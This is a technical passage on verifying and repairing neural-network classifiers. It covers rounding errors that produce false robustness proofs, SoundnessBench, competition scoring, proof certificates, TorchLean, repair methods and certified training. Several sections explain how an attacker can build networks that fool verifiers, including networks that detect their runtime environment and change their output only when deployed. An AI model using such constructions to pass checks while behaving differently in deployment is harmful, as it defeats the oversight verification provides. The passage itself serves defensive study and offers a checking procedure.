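Rounding inside the verifier can also produce a false proof. At a radius of 0.50000001, the smallest margin is −0.00000002, so the property fails. But single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a verifier that reads the radius in single precision rounds it to 0.5. It then checks a slightly smaller ball than the one in the query, finds a smallest margin of 0 and returns "proved".

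### Networks built to exploit rounding

Both errors above are tiny, and they matter only because the ball is at its limit. Someone who can choose the weights can make the errors much larger. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the order of a sum can change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Suppose an attacker gives the small network three more hidden units that always output 1, and adds them to class B's score with weights 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. In exact arithmetic they raise B's score by 1, and the smallest margin at ε = 0.4 falls from 0.2 to −0.8. A verifier that ignores rounding error and adds the three terms from left to right in single precision gets 0 instead of 1, so it still returns "proved". The same attack works in double precision with larger weights.

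Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make verifiers give wrong results in practice. For a trained network, they searched for inputs that refute the robustness claims of Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier, which uses integer programming. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. This second attack matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

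*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes as a limitation that the search found violated claims only for synthetic inputs, not for images from the test set. The paper's own attack found an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used roundoff errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack relies on numerical weaknesses in the verifier's integer-programming solver, and sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have these weaknesses.

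Szász and colleagues' own attack, published in 2025, works even if the verifier makes no error. For example, the three extra units can be moved from class B's score to class A's, replacing A's original constant of 1. In exact arithmetic A still scores 1, so the property holds at ε = 0.4 and a sound verifier can correctly prove it. But a deployed program that adds from left to right in single precision gives A a score of 0, and B wins at (0.1, 0) by 0.2 to 0. A program that uses double precision, or adds the terms in the second order above, satisfies the proved property.

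Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the environment they run in and change their classification only when those features are present. They write that every sound verifier they know of gives wrong verdicts on these networks, because it bounds the output of the network computed in real-number arithmetic rather than that of the deployed network.

### Export errors

A proof can also be about the wrong network, because the exported file can differ from the program that runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. An exporter that records a single run of the model can miss branches not taken in that run. ONNX operators have versions, so the meaning of an ONNX file depends partly on the software that reads it. Conversion can also change padding, masks and axis order without an error message.

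Missing preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose the deployed program doubles each raw input before passing it to the small network, but the exported file omits this step. A proof at ε = 0.4 then covers raw changes of only up to 0.2. For raw changes of up to 0.4, the smallest margin is −0.6.

### SoundnessBench

Bugs in verifiers are hard to notice because on difficult queries nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant could refute any of these queries, so no other tool's results contradicted Marabou's. The organisers later found Marabou's results unsound and traced the problem to its use of an external solver.

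Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a benchmark of networks with known counterexamples that attacks don't find. A verifier that returns "proved" for an input with a planted counterexample must have made an error. They trained 26 small networks on random synthetic data. Each network has ten inputs with a planted counterexample and ten without, so developers cannot assume that every input has one.

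Each planted counterexample lies near a corner of the ball, with every input feature moved by at least 98% of the radius. The training loss has two parts:

- One part pushes the network to misclassify the planted point, but stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for attacks to find.
- The other is adversarial training, which runs PGD in every ball and trains the network to classify what it finds correctly. It reuses the perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training, since training on new ones alone tended to undo the earlier progress.

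After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each ball again, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. These attacks did not find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On the two networks they examined more closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the balls had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

They then tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned up to ten false proofs, depending on whether they split ReLUs or inputs, and all of these were on networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou returned 29 false proofs, with ten on a network with tanh units and 19 on vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned none, but neither could read the vision transformers.

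The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean, and the stride is the distance between neighbouring windows. The library handled average pooling correctly only when the stride equalled the width of the window, and otherwise gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

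A verifier can pass this test by failing to finish. PyRAT proved only a quarter of the ordinary queries on the simplest convolutional networks and an eighth on the next simplest, so it passed partly because it seldom returned "proved". The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark checks both possible verdicts. It encodes 50 random logical formulas with a solution and 50 without one, so the right verdict is known for all 100 queries.

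### Disputed verdicts in the competition

When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues discovered counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because rounding differed between the two. They therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring required an exact violation in the evaluation environment, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of incorrect results in the regular track:

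| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Drop in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. For each tool in the table, the increase in errors equals the drop in accepted proofs, so the additional errors are proofs contradicted by a counterexample that the tolerance newly admitted. SobolBox accounts for most of them, but it works by sampling, and its developer calls its "proved" answers unsound. The other four tools account for 51.

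Those 51 proofs may still be correct. At ε = 0.4999999, the small network's smallest margin is 0.0000002, so the property is true. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the point (0.4999999, 0) would still count as a counterexample, and the organisers would penalise a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues raise this objection in their report on the 2026 competition. In that competition, a claimed counterexample had to lie exactly within the input bounds, and the organisers ran it on a processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool received full points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof.

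Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so the new rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software. In the 2026 count, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Agate, an unfinished tool in its first year, had 955. The count includes missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, and none of Agate's counterexamples was accepted, so many of its 955 may not be false proofs.

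### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate lets a simpler program confirm a "proved" verdict without trusting the verifier. When every constraint in a case is linear, the certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. By Farkas' lemma, linear constraints have no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them cancels every variable and leaves a false statement about numbers. The multipliers for inequalities must be non-negative, while those for equations can have either sign.

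For the small network at ε = 0.4, take the case where both units are on. A counterexample would have to satisfy all four of these constraints:

```
1 ×   1 − h1 − h2  < 0      class B wins
1 ×   h1 − x1 − x2 = 0      first unit on
1 ×   h2 − x1 + x2 = 0      second unit on
2 ×   x1 − 0.4     ≤ 0      right-hand edge of the square
```

Multiplying each constraint by the multiplier on its left and adding the results gives 0.2 < 0, which is false, so the case contains no counterexample. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

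A whole proof is a tree of cases with one such list at the end of each branch. The branch-and-bound proof from the previous section has three final cases. In each one, the constraint that class B wins has a multiplier of 1, and the certificate adds these constraints:

| Case | Constraints and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | 1 × (h1 = 0), 1 × (h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.4), ½ × (x1 ≤ 0.4), ½ × (−x2 ≤ 0.4) | 0.2 < 0 |
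| First on, second off | 1 × (h1 = x1 + x2), 1 × (h2 = 0), 1 × (x1 ≤ 0.4), 1 × (x2 ≤ 0.4) | 0.2 < 0 |
| Both on | 1 × (h1 = x1 + x2), 1 × (h2 = x1 − x2), 2 × (x1 ≤ 0.4) | 0.2 < 0 |

The checker must confirm that each split includes both the "on" and "off" cases, that each constraint comes from the network, the ball or the splits leading to that case, and that the sums are right. The first row also uses the upper face of the triangle for the second unit. That face is valid only if x1 − x2 stays between −0.8 and 0.8, so the certificate must justify these limits too.

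A checker can avoid rounding by doing the sums in exact fractions. The multipliers usually come from floating-point calculations and may be slightly off, but a remainder of 0.2 leaves room for small errors. At ε = 0.5 the sum for the last case is 0 < 0, which is still false, but a small error in a multiplier can remove the contradiction.

Checking one case takes a single pass over its constraints, with no search, but checking a whole certificate can be slow because it may contain many cases. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for one of the ACAS Xu properties, and each split adds a final case. If each case needed a thousand multipliers of eight bytes, the certificate would take about 12 gigabytes. A verifier based on bound propagation could store its slopes and split multipliers instead, which take less space. The checker would then skip the verifier's search for good values, but it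 would still have to repeat a backward pass for every case. Some robust networks probably have no short certificate, because short certificates for every robust network would imply that NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers each work with only one base verifier, so they cannot be used to test the others. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

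### What TorchLean formalises

A certificate shows that a set of constraints has no solution, but not that the constraints describe the network. TorchLean establishes that link in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof. A user writes the network in Lean, in a style similar to the PyTorch library's, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can compute with real numbers, simulated single-precision numbers, intervals or linear bounds. The user can therefore run and verify the network from the same definition, without an export step.

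George and colleagues prove in Lean that, for supported graphs, the program that computes gradients returns the correct derivative. TorchLean also computes interval and CROWN-style bounds and checks certificates from outside verifiers against the graph, so an error in an outside verifier should not cause TorchLean to accept a false proof. The proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, which George and colleagues treat as external interfaces. Anyone who deploys a network through these routines still has to trust that they compute what the graph specifies.

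### A procedure for checking a verdict

For a network that somebody intends to deploy, the following steps cover most of these failures:

1. Replay every counterexample in the deployed program, with the same hardware, precision and preprocessing. If the violation disappears there, the point is probably very close to the class boundary, and a slightly smaller radius is safer to claim.
2. Require a margin of at least some τ > 0 instead of 0. When a program adds n products, the rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. In the half-precision example at the start of this section, the total error is at most about 0.0005, so τ = 0.001 is enough and reduces the largest provable radius only from 0.5 to 0.4995. For the network with weights of 16,777,216, the formula gives an error of up to about 6, which is a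 clear warning not to rely on the proof.
3. Use a verifier that rounds outward, meaning that it rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, including the limits of the ball. This protects against rounding in the verifier. To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must also widen each unit's limits by the error from step 2, since errors in one layer carry over to the next.
4. Run a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's bounding code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs on the average-pooling networks.
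5. Keep the certificate if the verifier produces one, together with the exact network and property files. Otherwise, record the tool's version and settings so that someone can repeat the run. A certificate applies only to the weights it was made for, so any later change to the network, including a repair, needs a new one.

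## Turning a failed property into a repair target

A counterexample that passes these checks shows that the network is wrong at one input. Correcting only that input can leave other violations in the ball, so a repair needs a target that covers the whole ball. It also needs to specify what should stay the same outside the ball.

### The repair problem

Let θ stand for the network's weights and biases, and θ₀ for their values before the repair. The specification lists balls B1, …, Bk, each with its correct class, and margin_i is the margin computed for the class of ball Bi. The repair problem is then to

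minimise ‖θ − θ₀‖

subject to margin_i(x, θ) ≥ τ for every i and every x in Bi.

The required margin τ should be positive. If ties count as passes, as they have so far, a network whose weights and biases are all zero satisfies every robustness property, because it gives all classes the same score at every input. Minimising the distance makes a repair unlikely to produce this network but doesn't rule it out. The hand calculations below still use τ = 0 to match the earlier ones.

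Parameter distance is only one possible objective. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) allows any measure of performance, such as the training loss. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) uses no such objective and acknowledges the concern that the repaired network could behave very differently from the original. Constraints can also protect existing behaviour. In the "multi-objective" repair of *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the new network must satisfy a property that the original violated, without violating any property on a second list. For local robustness, the second list could contain the balls in which a verifier has already proved the original network robust.

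In the small network at ε = 0.6, suppose the repair may change only class A's constant a and the weights v1 and v2 that class B's score gives to the hidden units. All three are 1 at the start. While v1 and v2 are non-negative, class B's score is a convex function of the input, so it is largest at a corner of the square. It equals 1.2·v1 at (0.6, 0.6), 1.2·v2 at (0.6, −0.6) and 0 at the other two corners. The property therefore holds exactly when a is at least 1.2·v1 and at least 1.2·v2. Three repairs just meet this condition:

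| What changes | a | v1 and v2 | Sum of changes (ℓ1) | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the constant | 1.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the weights | 1 | 5/6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| All three | 12/11 | 10/11 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A minimal repair changes the parameters as little as possible in the chosen norm. The repair in the first row is minimal in ℓ1, and the one in the last row is minimal in ℓ∞. All three repairs move the class boundary to h1 + h2 = 1.2, so the repaired networks agree on the class of every input. Parameter distance is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a repair changes the network's behaviour.

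The specification also has to say which parameters may change, and this can determine whether a repair exists. Suppose (0.3, 0.8), which lies outside the square, belongs to class B and must still be classified as B after the repair. B's score at that point is 1.1·v1, which cannot exceed a if a is at least 1.2·v1, so no choice of the three parameters works. A repair does exist if the first layer may change too. With h1 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2), v2 = 0.75 and a = 0.92, class B scores at most 0.9 in the square and 0.95 at (0.3, 0.8).

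### Corrected points and proved regions

A pointwise repair guarantees the right class at finitely many inputs, and a region repair guarantees it on whole sets such as balls. Suppose we knew only the counterexample (0.6, 0.6). The smallest ℓ1 change that corrects it lowers v1 to 5/6, which brings B's score down to 1. This change leaves v2 as it was because the second hidden unit is off at that input. The property is still false after the repair, since class B wins by 1.2 to 1 at (0.6, −0.6) and by 1.1 to 1 at (0.6, 0).

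Correcting both right-hand corners would have fixed the whole square, because the maximum is always at one of them. In a larger network, finding a finite set of points whose correction fixes the whole region takes a separate computation, and a random sample is seldom such a set. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) applied ordinary fine-tuning to as many sampled points as their region method used. The fine-tuned network usually classified all of these samples correctly, but that did not guarantee correct classification of the inputs between them.

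If a network is proved robust within a ball, even attacks stronger than the one that found the known errors will fail there, barring the rounding and export problems described above.

### Generalisation, locality and drawdown

The constraints say nothing about inputs outside the listed balls, so we have to measure the effect there. A repair generalises if it also corrects similar inputs that were not on the list, and it is local if the network behaves as before on dissimilar inputs. Drawdown is the loss of correct behaviour elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure these effects on two further sets of inputs:

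- generalisation = accuracy after the repair minus accuracy before it, on inputs that resemble the repaired ones;
- drawdown = accuracy before the repair minus accuracy after it, on inputs that do not.

In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clean images but on only 19.5% of images with added fog. Each region in the specification was the straight line of images from a clean digit to its foggy version, which covers every amount of fog in between. Repairing one layer for 100 such lines raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images to 65.5%, a generalisation of 46 percentage points, and drawdown on clean images stayed below 6 points.

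For local robustness, measuring generalisation on balls left off the list is more informative. Raising a to 1.2 also makes the small network robust in the ball of radius 0.6 around (−0.1, 0), where the smallest margin rises from −0.1 to 0.1. In the ball of the same radius around (0.1, 0), the smallest margin rises from −0.4 to −0.2, so the network is still not robust there.

A difference in accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. If a repair corrects fifty test images and breaks fifty others, the drawdown is zero. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the model got right before the repair and wrong after it. This rate matters when people have learned which of a system's answers they can rely on.

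### Choosing the balls and the radius

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two main sources of properties to repair: failures seen in operation, and requirements that developers write in advance, such as those for ACAS Xu. For local robustness, a sensible list starts with the balls that a verifier reported as violated, after somebody has checked the label of each centre. Some of these balls should be held out to test whether the repair generalises. Balls already proved robust can be added as constraints to preserve, though each one makes the repair problem larger.

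The radius should be based on the expected disturbance, such as the known error of a sensor, and can differ between balls. It must also stay below ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest input whose true class differs. Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly for photographs, but people can check whether the label still applies to images near the edge of the ball.

Conflicts between balls are easier to detect. If a ball labelled A and a ball labelled B share an input, the score for A would have to exceed the score for B by τ at that input, and the score for B would have to exceed the score for A by τ, which no weights can achieve. Two balls in the same norm overlap whenever the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii. With radius 0.6, a ball around (0, 0) labelled A and one around (1, 0) labelled B share the strip where x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Checking the distances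 between all pairs of differently labelled centres before the repair avoids a search that cannot succeed. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is always too large, because every such ball contains the image whose pixels are all 0.5.

When balls overlap, one can shrink the radii or remove a ball. Even if no balls overlap, a repair is not guaranteed, as the example of (0.3, 0.8) showed.

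### Objections to norm balls

Enforcing robustness in a ball that is too large can make a classifier worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if a small change alters its true class but not the network's answer. Their attack makes one from an MNIST digit by searching for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it without leaving the ball. They also edited 50 images by hand and asked 40 people to label the results.

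At ℓ∞ radius 0.4, people saw a different digit in 37 of 100 automatically generated examples and in 88% of the hand-made ones. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. Its answers matched the human labels on 63% of the automatically generated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images in which people saw a different digit.

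A smaller radius helps but may not remove the problem. Networks trained for robustness at radii below 0.1 still did worse than an undefended network on these examples. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, although networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one. The evidence comes from MNIST, where strong robustness was achievable at the time, and one person looking for failures produced the hand-made examples. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task, so we cannot expect a perfect replacement for norms.

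A wrong label causes a similar error even in a small ball. One mislabelled image among thousands may have little effect in ordinary training, but in a repair specification it is a binding constraint, and a successful repair guarantees the wrong class throughout the ball. The distance check will reveal the conflict if the ball overlaps a correctly labelled one. It will not detect an isolated mistake, so people should review the labels of all listed centres.

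Norm balls can also leave out changes that really occur. Shifting a high-contrast image by one pixel can change some pixels from black to white, so no useful ℓ∞ ball contains the shifted image. Changing the brightness of the whole image moves all pixels together, but a ball that contains this change also contains every combination of independent pixel changes up to the same size, so the network has to be robust to far more than the application needs.

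One reply is to describe the realistic changes directly. Duong, Le and colleagues, in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, do this for coordinated changes such as filters. Their tool, VeriS, encodes the change as a small network and joins it to the classifier, so existing verifiers can handle the result as an ordinary local robustness problem. With such verifiers, VeriS proved 78% of the specifications in an evaluation with 5,508 verification problems on images, audio and health data.

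We can work through the same construction by hand on the small network. Suppose the only realistic disturbance changes x2 and leaves x1 at zero. We put a layer before the network that takes one number t and outputs (0, t). Class B's score is then ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|, so the network is robust for every t between −1 and 1. Over the full square, it is robust only up to ε = 0.5. Repairing it over the square at ε = 0.6 would therefore change a network that is already safe against this disturbance.

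A simulator can produce more complex changes, such as different weather or a pedestrian in a different position. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include the simulator g in the property, which becomes "for every setting s of the simulator, the network's answer on the image g(s) is acceptable for s". The setting specifies where the pedestrians are, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The guarantee covers only images that the simulator can produce, and a verifier has to analyse the simulator as well as the network. The lines of foggy images are a simpler case of this.

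Defining the set of inputs by a range of fog or rotation instead of a radius does not change the form of the repair problem. It also does not correct a wrong label, and the range can be too large, just as a radius can.

### Why repair is harder than verification

Verification determines whether a network with fixed parameters satisfies the property for all inputs in the ball. In repair, the parameters can change, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of them makes the property hold for all inputs in every listed ball. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but checking a proposed repair requires solving a verification problem, which is itself co-NP-complete.

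Wurm's preprint of September 2026 gives upper bounds for a version in which at most k parameters may change:

- If the new values must come from a finite grid, as in a quantised network, repair is in Σ₂ᴾ. This class contains problems that ask whether some choice can withstand every challenge, where both are short and each challenge is quick to check.
- If the new values can be any real numbers within linear limits, repair is in ∃∀ℝ. Here the choice and the challenges consist of real numbers, and the check involves polynomial equations and inequalities.

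Polynomials appear because weights in different layers multiply each other. If w is the weight that the first hidden unit gives to x1, class B's score contains the product v1·w·x1 when that unit is on. This product is linear in x1 during verification, because v1 and w are fixed. In repair all three can vary, so adding the weights as variables to an integer-programming verifier makes the problem nonlinear.

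An upper bound shows that a problem is no harder than the hardest problems in its class. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete in both cases, which would make it as hard as those problems, but he proves neither. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) had already called repair Σ₂-complete on the grounds that it adds a quantifier to verification. That argument supports at most an upper bound, since completeness also requires proving that every problem in the class can be converted into a repair problem.

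Wurm does prove completeness for a related question, in which each weight can vary within a small interval, as in analogue hardware. Deciding whether some allowed weights and some input together produce a bad output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time.

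The two versions of repair also differ in practice because many tools search over real numbers and then round. Rounding the ℓ∞-minimal repair of the small network to two decimals gives a = 1.09 and sets both weights to 0.91. The smallest margin is then 1.09 − 1.2 × 0.91 = −0.002, so the rounded network violates the property. Repair tools avoid the general problem by changing only one layer, fixing the on/off states of the ReLUs, or using a search that may fail.

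### Heuristic repair

Many tools work without the guarantee and look for the part of the network that seems responsible for the errors. Arachne uses gradients to score each weight by how much it affects misclassified inputs compared with correctly classified ones, then searches for better values with an evolutionary algorithm. CARE estimates each unit's causal effect on the unwanted behaviour and adjusts the units with the largest effects.

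Two more recent tools follow the same plan but identify the parts of the network responsible for the failure differently. *DeepProv*, by Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), records how activations flow through the network on ordinary and adversarial inputs, then changes or switches off the units that distinguish the two, leaving the weights alone. Repairing one layer this way improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. SHARPEN, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, ranks layers and then units by estimated Shapley values, which in game theory measure each participant's contribution to a result. It then searches for new parameters without using gradients, so it does not depend on a particular activation function.

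The part of the network identified as faulty depends on the inputs used. At (0.6, 0.6) in the small network, the derivative of class B's score is 1.2 with respect to v1 and 0 with respect to v2. A gradient-based method would therefore select v1, which leads to the incomplete repair described earlier.

Success here is measured on a finite set of inputs. For adversarial attacks, Sun and colleagues count a repair as successful if the measured attack success rate is below one threshold and the loss of accuracy is below another, although other attacks may still work. A failed search is not evidence that no repair exists, whereas some provable methods can rule out a repair for a given layer.

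A study by You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the test errors on the smallest network but only 0.34% on the largest. On average, methods that edit individual units lowered accuracy by about 1%, while those that retrain the whole model raised it by 0.17%. Fixing errors did not necessarily improve robustness. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, raised accuracy on MNIST from 97.9% to 98.6%, but the repaired model's attack success rate was about 7% worse than before. No method did best on accuracy, robustness, fairness and negative flips together.

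A heuristic repair can still be a good first attempt, because a verifier can check the result. If the tool changes activations, as DeepProv does, the exported file must include those changes.

### Choosing a repair method

The main alternatives suit different specifications:

| Method | Data needed | Where it fits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on verified bounds | The training data or a close substitute | Thousands of balls, image-sized inputs | None for a given ball until a verifier proves it |
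| Counterexample loop | Enough to preserve accuracy | A modest number of balls that a verifier can settle | Every listed ball, if the loop ends |
| Direct weight edits | Only the specification | Many single points, or regions of very low dimension | Every listed point or region, or a proof that the chosen layer cannot be repaired |
| Added patches | Only the specification | A few faulty regions of a ReLU network | The listed regions, at the cost of a larger network |

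The choice between repair and retraining often depends first on whether the original training set is available. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it may be private or lost, which rules out full retraining. If it is available and the aim is robustness on future inputs, retraining is the natural choice, since a list of balls covers only the inputs somebody thought to include.

Without that data, the dimension of the regions matters most. An ℓ∞ ball around a 784-pixel digit has about 10²³⁶ corners, so methods that enumerate corners cannot handle it. Ma and colleagues report that one such method, APRNN, needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for a single 16-dimensional region. They avoid enumeration by correcting early layers and checking the result with fast bounds. When every pixel can vary, that approach or a counterexample loop is more realistic than an exact weight edit.

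A pointwise weight edit is enough when the application needs only a few known inputs corrected, and it works with any activation function. If the application needs a guarantee for whole balls, every method in the table depends on a specification with the right labels and radii, so checking both is worth the time.

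## Retraining on verified bounds

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss function. It lowers the loss at the worst scores that the bounds allow anywhere in the ball around each example, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss at the example itself. The resulting networks are easier to verify but classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinarily trained networks do.

### The loss over a ball

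The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. Let mᵢ be the correct class's score minus the score of class i. Then

loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. For robustness, the quantity to minimise is the largest loss in the ball. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so there are two common substitutes:

- Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and uses the loss at the worst input found. This is never more than the true worst loss.
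- Certified training computes a lower bound on each mᵢ over the ball and puts these bounds into the formula. The result is never less than the true worst loss, because the loss rises whenever any mᵢ falls.

In the small network at ε = 0.6, the margin is 1 at the centre (loss 0.31) and −0.2 at the worst input (loss 0.80). The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.8 on the margin (loss 1.17), and intervals give −1.4 (loss 1.62). PGD can find the worst input here, so adversarial training would use the loss of 0.80.

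The bounds are computed with additions, multiplications and maximums, so software can differentiate them with respect to the weights. Suppose both of class B's weights equal w, which starts at 1. The interval bound on the margin is 1 − 2.4w, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is about 1.93. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w to about 0.81. The network is now robust at radius 0.6, but the interval bound is still negative, at −0.94, so training keeps lowering w.

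The loss keeps falling after the bound proves the property, so training on this ball alone would lower w to 0, where the network assigns every input to class A. Examples of class B, such as (2, 0), prevent this. Class B's score there is 4w, so lowering w raises the loss.

### Why training on attacks is not enough

Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, but verifiers can prove little about the robustness of the resulting networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds per image. At radius 2/255, the network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.26% of all test images, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the 500. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and 0%.

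Unstable units are part of the reason. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated their number by sampling 50 points in each ball and counting the units that switched between on and off. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many as one trained by an advanced adversarial method. Adversarial training also reduced the number compared with ordinary training, but by less than training on interval bounds did.

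### The radius nobody asked for

If training stops as soon as its own bound proves the property, a looser bound requires a larger change to the network. These are the results for the small network at a target radius of 0.6, when only w may change:

| Bound | Lower bound on the margin | Largest w it proves | True robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 − 1.2w | 0.833 | 0.6 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 − 1.8w | 0.556 | 0.9 |
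| Intervals | 1 − 2.4w | 0.417 | 1.2 |

Interval training makes the network robust over twice the specified radius, which is harmful if the inputs in the added region really belong to class B. For example, the original network assigns (1, 0) to B by 2 to 1. The first two repairs still assign it to B, with scores of 1.67 and 1.11 for B, but the interval repair lowers B's score to 0.83 and changes the class to A.

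Training can also tighten the interval bound by changing the first layer. Let h1 = ReLU(x1 + c·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − c·x2), where c starts at 1. The true smallest margin is 1 − 1.2w for every c between 0 and 1, but the interval bound is 1 − 1.2w(1 + c). Gradient descent therefore lowers c as well as w. At c = 0 the interval bound is exact and w can stay at 0.833, but the network no longer depends on x2. It assigns (0, 1.3) to class A, whereas the original network assigned it to B.

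Something similar happens in large networks. Mao and colleagues describe earlier findings that interval training brings the interval bounds close to the best possible ones by strongly constraining the weights.

### The training schedule

Interval errors grow rapidly with depth, so a deep network trained at the full radius from the start would see bounds too loose to be useful. Training therefore starts with small balls. In the small network, intervals already prove a margin of 0.6 at radius 0.1. Kaulen and colleagues describe the usual schedule, in which an epoch is one pass through the training data:

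1. For a few warm-up epochs, train on the ordinary loss.
2. During the ramp-up, increase the radius from 0 to its final value, exponentially for the first quarter of the epochs and linearly after that. The loss in this phase is κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(verified loss), and κ originally fell from 1 to 0.
3. Continue at the full radius, lowering the learning rate in stages.

Training on verified bounds originally needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with specially chosen starting weights, an extra term in the loss, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. The schedule begins from fresh weights and nothing in the loss keeps the parameters near their previous values, so it usually produces a new network rather than a small change to the old one.

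Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the settings together and found that changing κ gradually, which later studies had dropped as unnecessary, was important for plain interval training and for CROWN-IBP, a method described below. Training with a larger radius than the target often helped too. With better settings, plain interval training on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) reached 32.12% accuracy on unaltered images and 21.60% certified accuracy, compared with 26.77% and 19.82% in CTBench.

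### Why looser bounds often train better

Training on intervals has usually produced better networks than training on linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which overstate the worst loss by less. Jovanović and colleagues examined the reasons in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) and found two properties that matter besides tightness.

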